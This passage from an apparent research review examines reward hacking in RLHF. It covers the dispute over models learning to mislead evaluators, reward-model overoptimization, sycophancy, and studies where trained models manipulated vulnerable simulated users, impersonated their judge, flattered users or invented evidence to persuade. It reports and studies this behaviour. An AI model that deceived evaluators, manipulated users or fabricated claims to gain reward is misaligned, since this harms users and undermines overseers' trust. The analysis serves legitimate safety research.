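| | Model | Order | Story | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | Llama 2 | Answer first | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Rose | Fell slightly |
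| All three changes | Llama 3.1 | Reasoning first | Full for both | Rose | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Reasoning first | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Rose | Stayed near chance |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so they are good evidence that the missing text kept accuracy low. The first and last rows have the same missing text, but accuracy fell in only one of them. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as a rising training reward with falling accuracy, and by that definition it had disappeared before anyone restored the story.

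The new model, the new prompts, or both could have made this difference. Llama 3.1 is a stronger model and may have been less prone to settle on a single letter. The prompts could matter because a policy that reasons before answering can use the reasoning to choose its answer, rather than only to justify one it has already given. Separating the two effects would take at least one more run, such as Llama 3.1 with the original prompts and shortened stories. Each run with long texts took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the critics, who had an academic budget, did not do the additional run.

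Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result looks fragile whether the model or the prompts made the difference. If the model did, the result may not carry over to other models even under unrealistic conditions. If the prompts did, making them slightly more realistic was enough to remove the result. But the ablation also counts against their own statement that the reward hacking in simulation was entirely due to the missing information, because the information was missing in the ablation too and reward hacking, as they define it, was absent.

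The difference between the first and last rows may also be less meaningful than it looks. The original fall in accuracy was less than two points. If a model starts near chance, as Llama 3.1 did in the run with all three changes, its accuracy cannot fall much further unless it learns to prefer wrong answers. And the ablation still counts as reward hacking under Wen and colleagues' wider definition, which includes cases where correctness stays flat.

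### What accuracy alone cannot show

Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge any of their models' answers. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a policy that doesn't exploit the reward model shouldn't exploit people either. That would follow if accuracy revealed every kind of exploitation, but a training reward can rise because more answers are right and the wrong ones are also more persuasive.

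Accuracy could rise from 49% to 72%, as in the repeated experiment, while the evaluators' false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did with the general reward model in the original experiment. In that case, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong before training, and evaluators would believe 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and evaluators would believe 20. People would be misled slightly less often, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch. The repeated experiment does not show that this happened, but ruling it out would require a test with human evaluators.

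The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups. They see no reason why the task-specific reward model would be immune, because it had no access to the story either. This argument is reasonable, but it applies less well to the programs. The reward for those came from running the code, and it was flawed because there were few tests, not because a text was missing.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

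Wen and colleagues reply that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment, because they wanted to know whether RLHF with a flawed reward produces models that deceive human evaluators. They describe the study as a "model organism", a term for an AI system that researchers build with a particular problem so that they can study it.

They deny that this makes the deception intentional, because they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive. They argue that if an exploitable reward were enough to make misbehaviour intentional, the same would be true of training on human preferences or on ROUGE.

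They also argue that the deception was unintended because the policy's behaviour differed enough from the flaws they had built into the rewards. The rewards for the reading task lacked information, and the policy learned to select evidence and argue persuasively. The programming reward used few tests, and the policy learned to write obscure programs that passed tests written by people.

Wen and colleagues defend the realism of the two restrictions separately. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. They say they did not mean to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage, and earlier research on supervising capable models had also used judges who could not read the whole story. They defend the shortened prompts by saying that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs. The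 largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other developers may not.

They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intended. They still regard the result as an example of unintended sophistry, and they think it is worth studying how details such as cut prompts affect deception.

### Weighing the critique and the reply

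Restricting the reward model's input is easier to defend than restricting the policy's. A rater with three minutes may well be unable to check an argument about a long text, and a reward model that has not seen the text is a crude imitation of such a rater. Even a hurried rater, though, can search for a quotation, which the reward model can't do. Cutting the policy's own input doesn't imitate any weakness of human judgement, and it keeps the policy from knowing the answer, so persuasion is almost the only way left to earn more reward.

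The two restrictions have different effects, which the table sets out.

| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees only the opening | Usually cannot find the answer, and has little to gain from finding it | Would gain from the right answer but usually cannot find it |
| Policy sees the whole story | Can often find the answer but has little to gain from doing so | Can often find the answer and gains from doing so |

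The original experiments and the ablation belong in the top left cell, and the run with all three changes belongs in the bottom right. The bottom left cell, where the policy knows more than its evaluator can check, is the most useful for judging the risk, because developers who use RLHF on difficult tasks are increasingly in this position. Neither side tested that case, so the dispute doesn't settle whether a policy that could find the right answer would still learn to argue for wrong ones.

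The reply also narrows the paper's original claim. Wen and colleagues wrote that sophistry emerged from "standard, innocuous practices", a description that would not lead a reader to expect a model organism. If flawed supervision was part of the design, the experiments show that RLHF can produce misleading models when supervision is weak, but they provide much less evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so or how large the effect is. Chandna and colleagues are right that the missing information makes the reading results unreliable for estimating either.

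The evaluators in the original study could read the full story, unlike the reward models, and still accepted many more wrong answers after the language model was trained, so the human judgements are not in doubt. The bugs affect the explanation of that change and how far it applies elsewhere. They matter least for the programs, because most problems fitted within the limit and the two-test reward did not depend on the text. The length limits may have encouraged denser code, but if the oracle run used the same limits, they cannot explain why the oracle run's programs were less misleading.

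Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they object to using these experiments as evidence of how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary training on annotators' judgements.

A later experiment shows that reward hacking does not require missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as the judge. Both models saw the whole question, and the judge read the full solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge had the information it needed to check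 a solution but not enough mathematical ability, since it could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues used no human evaluators, so it is unknown whether the wrong solutions that convinced the judge would also have convinced people.

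## Other comparisons of oracle and learned rewards

Wen and colleagues' oracle run removed both evaluator error and modelling error. Other experiments use training rewards with only one of these errors, or neither.

| Errors the training reward can contain | Source of the reward | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling error only | A reward model trained on labels that count as right by definition | Whatever supplied the labels |
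| Evaluator error only | An evaluator's own verdicts | Checked answers or a stronger evaluator |
| Both | A reward model trained on people's judgements | Checked answers or a known true reward |
| Neither | Checked answers | Checked answers, and how well people can judge the work |

### Modelling error alone

Measuring how optimisation exploits a reward model takes a great many labels, which are expensive to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised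 a policy against each proxy.

As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. The number a describes how much optimisation helps at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). (The second formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.)

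Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.2. Best-of-N then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. A better proxy that halves b doubles the height of the peak, but reaching it takes about 200 billion responses per prompt, so no one would see the decline in practice. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

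The coefficient *b* fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, while in reinforcement learning the coefficient *a* hardly depended on size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and delayed its decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this. Aouad and colleagues later supplied one, which implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

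A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways modelling error does damage. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any rise in the score reflects a rise in the true reward. But the true reward still keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in it. The decline probably comes from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length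 after it has stopped helping.

This design can't show people being misled, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition and evaluator error is therefore zero. If the gold model overrates confident prose, a policy that writes more of it counts as an improvement. When the gold score falls, the labeller is correctly rating the output as worse, so it has not been misled. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people want, and say that omitting this problem is their main limitation. Wu's best-of-N test has the same limitation.

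### Evaluator error alone

When the evaluator is a language model, developers can use its verdicts as the reward without a reward model. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues had a language model judge each solution eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward. They also trained the same starting policy on checked answers. The policy trained on checked answers peaked at 77.3% accuracy on new problems, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on the judge's verdicts.

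The policy trained on the judge's verdicts learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert commentary that impersonated the judge. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human marker would probably notice a solution that contained its own favourable verdict, so people are unlikely to make the same error as the judge.

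The checked answers also had a drawback, in that the policy earned more reward on training problems than on new ones, and this gap was much larger than under the judge. Kenton and colleagues do not know why the gap was larger.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the judge's errors on tasks that have no single correct answer. Its four main training runs differ only in the judge, a language model that checks responses against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then applies the same criteria, and a response meets a criterion only if all three agree that it does. The panel agrees with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with each other, but it can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the weaker judge.

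*SeekJudge* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that operate computer programs. A learned reward model and a set of fixed rules each judged every attempt at a task, and the reward model's verdict supplied the training reward. After 75 training steps with a reward model called CUAJudge, the agents' pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 points according to the rules. With the paper's own reward model, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

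A third reward model, OS-Themis, passed fewer attempts than the rules did throughout. Its pass rate rose by 7.9 points, of which the rules confirmed 5.0. A strict reward model may be harder to exploit, and some of the other 2.9 points could even be a correction, if OS-Themis had begun to accept good work that it used to reject. The experiment measures all disagreement between a reward model and the rules, whatever the cause. It has no human ratings, so it can't show whether users would have noticed the failures.

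### Both errors together

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues came close to separating modelling error from evaluator error. On tasks where a simulator could compute the true reward, they trained agents in three ways: on the true reward, on a reward model fitted to labels computed from the true reward, and on a reward model fitted to people's labels. The computed labels contain no evaluator error, so if agents trained with them do worse than agents trained on the true reward, the gap reflects modelling error. If agents trained with people's labels do worse still, the additional gap reflects evaluator error, at least in part.

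On the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 computed labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. People's labels ranged from half as useful as computed labels to equally useful. On the Atari games, people's labels often did about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might be due to labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace at which they worked.

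Human labels that differed from the oracle reward sometimes helped training. In a driving game where the agent rarely overtook another car by chance, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned faster from their labels than from the game's score.

Modelling error also produced odd behaviour without any human mistakes. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They kept up the same rally indefinitely, which anyone watching would see was wrong.

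These experiments used one training run per task for people's labels, but averaged three or five runs for the others. They also scored the agents with the simulator, not human judgement, so they did not measure anything like a false positive rate. The example of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from OpenAI's announcement of the work and is not among the tasks measured in the paper. It shows that an agent can fool its evaluators, but there is no figure for how often this happened.

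In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first studied what raters reward in language model responses. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each of 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

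Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the outcome depends on whether the available responses offer agreement, truth or both.

Sharma and colleagues next applied best-of-N sampling with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The reward model's training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. They compared this standard version with the same reward model given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The standard version consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the prompted version. The reward model could evidently detect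 many sycophantic answers but did not penalise them enough by default.

Optimisation sometimes reduced sycophancy. As N grew, the standard version selected fewer responses that adopted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they hoped to hear.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to agree with them persuasively. The researchers drew 4,096 responses to each misconception and selected one using the standard reward model, the prompted version, or an oracle that always preferred a truthful response. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the standard reward model's selections were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of the oracle's. The oracle probably selected sycophantic responses because none of the 4,096 was truthful. If the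 eight difficulty levels were equal in size, the hardest contained only about 33 misconceptions, so both percentages are rough.

The 50-point difference combines the raters' errors with the reward model's. A separate test suggests that the raters contributed. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with a misconception and a truthful one that explained why the misconception was wrong. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less often when the misconception was harder. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The crowdworkers did not judge the responses that the three reward models had selected, so the experiment can't show whether selection made the remaining false answers more convincing.

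Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from text-predicting base models to finished assistants. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models rarely abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. That training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences, so the result doesn't show that a flawed reward caused the behaviour.

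Using better raters doesn't separate the reward model's errors from the raters' errors either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy writes replies to patients, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scores them. The paper diagnoses reward hacking when the reward rises while the score on an outside benchmark falls. This could happen because the reward model mispredicts the psychologists' preferences, because the psychologists prefer replies that only seem helpful, or because the benchmark measures something else.

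### Correct answers that are hard to check

A reward for correct answers avoids the errors of both reward models and human judges, but it can still make a model's work harder to evaluate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

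The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each solution. The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the model had written them before training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions written after training, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the decline. The strict time limit probably made the decline larger, since longer solutions take longer to read, but more time would help less with solutions that made no sense.

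Wen and colleagues' oracle run had a similar side effect, with unconvincing explanations that left readers unsure. The cause may differ, because their reading model gave its answer before its argument. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its working first, so training favoured any working that helped the model reach the right result, whether or not a person could follow it.

The two studies also measure harm differently. Kirchner and colleagues measured how often contractors judged solutions correctly, so unclear writing counts as a harm. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, which unclear writing can lower.

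The prover–verifier game adds a reward for solutions that are easy to check. A small model, the verifier, learns from correct labels to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, gets more reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. After each round, a new verifier trains on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones.

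By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, and more of the solutions were correct. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method worked with verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It failed with a verifier as large as the prover and with one ten times smaller than those that worked.

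*The Answer Lies Within* (2025) also finds that human raters gave lower scores to explanations from models rewarded for accuracy alone than to those from models trained with a different reward. The models' task was to identify relationships between people, places and organisations mentioned in a text. The raters saw equal numbers of explanations for each kind of right and wrong answer, so the difference does not simply reflect how often the models were right.

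### An experiment with four rewards

To separate the two errors, researchers would need to score the same responses in four ways: by correctness, by people's labels, by a reward model trained on correct labels, and by a reward model trained on people's labels. Earlier studies cover parts of this design.

| Study | Correctness | Model of correct labels | People's labels used directly | Model of people's labels | People judged the results |
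|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, reading task | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Kirchner and colleagues used the score of a verifier, their model of correct labels, as the only reward. The policy eventually exploited the verifier, and accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. They repeated the training with a new verifier each round and found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. But the human data came from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect.

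Using people's labels directly is too expensive in reinforcement learning but possible with best-of-N. If a model wrote 16 responses to each of 200 questions, judging every response for three minutes would take 160 hours, slightly more than Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent in total. Researchers would then use each of the four scores to select from the same responses.

The selection should include a round restricted to wrong responses. Otherwise, the correctness score would choose a wrong response only when all 16 were wrong, and its false positive rate would cover only the hardest questions. Among wrong responses, the correctness score selects at random, which provides a natural baseline. New evaluators should judge the selected responses, because the people who supplied the labels have already approved many of them. The results might look like this, with invented false positive rates:

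| | Correct labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used directly | 40% | 53% |
| Reward model trained on the labels | 44% | 62% |

Here evaluator error alone adds 13 points and modelling error alone adds 4. Together they add 22, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. That excess would suggest that the reward model exaggerates the raters' mistakes, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models exaggerated people's liking for certain styles. The combined effect could also be smaller than the sum, because a reward model averages over many raters and so may smooth out the careless slips that affect individual labels.

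With 200 wrong responses per cell, the difference between two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. That is enough to detect the invented effect of evaluator error, but detecting the invented effect of modelling error would take about 1,200 questions.

The policy, the raters and both reward models would need access to the same text, or missing information could again explain the result. The two reward models should start from the same model and train on the same responses, with only the labels changed.

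Best-of-16 changes a policy only slightly, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the experiment should continue with reinforcement learning on the three rewards that don't need people to label every response. Comparing the two reward models would be the most informative, because both take the argument as well as the answer as input. If their policies were correct about equally often, but new evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the one trained with the model of people's labels, the raters' mistakes would be the likely cause.

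## When the reward comes from users or audiences

Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence about training on annotators' judgements, but they accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models. Annotators usually follow written guidelines and judge replies to other people's prompts, whereas users judge replies to their own questions and often have a stake in the answer. For example, a user who wants to quit their job may reward a chatbot for encouraging them, while an annotator reading the same conversation gains nothing from the encouragement. Users also see only the conversation, usually with no second reply to compare and no record of what else the system did.

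A model can also learn something about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. The main exception is when annotators chat with the model and reveal something about themselves.

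A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a share q of people rate a harmful reply a points higher than an honest one, and everyone else rates it b points lower. Giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by

qa − (1 − q)b

If q is 2%, this is positive only when a is more than 49 times b. But a model that can recognise the 2% can give the harmful reply only to those users, which raises the average rating by qa, however small q is. If the model has only partial evidence about whether a user belongs to the 2%, the harmful reply raises the expected rating when the probability that the user does is above b/(a + b).

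### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to be safe. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. They used no reward model, so within the simulation the errors came from the user's ratings rather than from a poor prediction of them.

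At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating.

| Conversation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
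| Advice on a risky choice | Trying the risky thing and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had shown very little of it in most of these conversations. It also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model saw notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through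 the week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but advised against it when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The model also learned to target gameable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colours even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In a further test, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users in this test were gameable, so about 79% of the harmful conversations were with gameable users. If only 2% of users had been gameable and the model had behaved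 harmfully at the same rates, that share would have been 7%. But the rates would probably change, because mistaken guesses reduce the model's reward more when gameable users are rare.

These experiments show that a model can learn through reinforcement learning which users to manipulate, without anyone telling it to. They don't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. The simulated users also have different weaknesses. The therapy users like a reply that harms them, while the booking users can't see that the booking failed, much like the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages.

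Williams and colleagues did not train a model on an oracle reward, though they could have done so quite easily for bookings by rewarding the model for reporting the error. The therapy experiment provides a partial substitute, because the same model, in the same training run, behaved well with users whose ratings favoured good advice. This suggests that the gameable ratings, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the harmful behaviour.

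Mixing standard safety data into the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. The tests were also weak at detecting the harmful behavior. Scores often barely changed after training on gameable users, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's.

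The other fix used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but less than the researchers expected. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the policy stopped lying about success and instead asked users whether they really wanted to make the trip. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error.

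### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar reward on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could add a heart to a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with helpfulness and safety scores based on annotators' judgements. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight the hearts received.

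| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, so a 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the increase is 19% to 37% if the prompts are independent, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because one person can send many prompts.

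Users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained chatbots therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This looks like modelling error, since the reward model had learned to give goodbyes a high score when they were a sign that the conversation had gone well, not the reason users liked it.

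But real users also gave more hearts, so the training did more than exploit the reward model. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version that users liked most also scored lowest for helpfulness on a model of annotators' preferences, so users and annotators were evidently rewarding different things.

The version with no weight on hearts is a good control for the effect of the user signal, but its reward is still imperfect. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so its score could rise without any improvement in accuracy. Because the live test counted hearts, it can't show whether users believed more false replies.

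Exploiting a reward model does not always please users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that its developers trained to hold users' interest. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50–65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers also noticed that the chatbot used too many emojis. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

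### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, gives a more detailed and more cautious explanation.

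The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, among other things. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the model did well on offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

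OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. It has seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory generally does so. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It does not report training a version of the update without the user ratings, which would have tested the explanation directly.

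The explanation is plausible because a small change in weights can reverse what a combined reward favours. The reward tilt of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its components' tilts. Suppose the main reward has a tilt of −0.5 towards agreement and the user ratings have a tilt of +1.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.1, so light optimisation makes the model less agreeable. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the total to +0.1, and light optimisation then makes the model more agreeable.

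The trial with users was also a poor safeguard, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it improves both the reward and the test result.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to weigh hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction more heavily. It did not promise in either account to stop training on user ratings.

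The episode is the best evidence in this section that approval from real users can mislead a developer, but it is weak evidence that the model deceived those users. User feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognise the problem, so at least some users noticed it. There was no oracle condition, and OpenAI did not publish a measure of how often users accepted false or harmful advice.

### Rewarding changes of belief

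Some rewards measure whether a model has influenced its audience, regardless of whether the audience approves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These behaviours increased even when the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so a behaviour may still be fairly rare after a large increase.

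*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where false claims are easier to identify. Its data come from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played the listener and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty after each of three rounds of argument. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability plus a small formatting bonus, regardless of whether its claims were true.

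A neutral listener started with a belief of 50% and a stubborn one with 10%. Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the stubborn listener, the average increase in belief rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters and from 37 to 86 points for one with 8 billion. The largest possible increase was 90 points.

The prosecutors also invented more evidence. After 100 training steps, those trained against the neutral listener gave false information in 73% of games, and those trained against the stubborn one did so in nearly all games. In trials held out for testing, prosecutors facing the stubborn listener went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. One cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection date from 1913 or earlier. The trained models also made up more claims in two tasks they had not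 trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice.

The listener's instructions probably explain part of the difference. The stubborn listener was told to ignore rhetoric and demand decisive, corroborated proof, which the real evidence often could not provide. But both listeners were told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A sceptical listener who can't check the evidence gives the prosecutor a reason to invent stronger evidence.

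The study shows that training can teach a model to exploit an audience that trusts unverified claims, but because the listeners are models, it doesn't show that people would believe the same claims. A human juror might well have questioned the surveillance video. Some of the tactics, such as announcing that the evidence now puts the probability of guilt above 90%, also seem better suited to persuading a model than a person. The study also had no oracle condition, such as one that rewarded the prosecutor for moving the listener towards the probability that the full evidence supports.

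Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the misconduct. Listing forbidden strategies in the prompt helped a little before training, and first teaching the prosecutor to imitate honest arguments helped more. Both effects faded once training rewarded only belief change, although prosecutors that had imitated a stronger model's arguments still committed somewhat less misconduct.

A direct penalty worked better. Another model checked each game for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as false information, threats or telling the listener what to believe, and the researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each kind it found. They also listed the forbidden strategies in the prompt. After 200 steps of this training, the average number of kinds used fell by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the larger. The reductions were 72% and 60% when the prosecutors first learned to imitate the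 stronger model's honest arguments.

The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive. Training them only to change beliefs increased their effect on belief by 76% and 132%, but adding the penalty reduced these gains to about 27% and 26%. When the honest examples were also included, the gains were 31% and 49%.

The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts, possibly because it applied only once per kind of misconduct. A prosecutor who had made one false claim could make five more without further penalty. The same model assigned the penalties and measured the results, so the results could omit misconduct that it had failed to recognise. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, and half of the models in that check had trained with the penalty.

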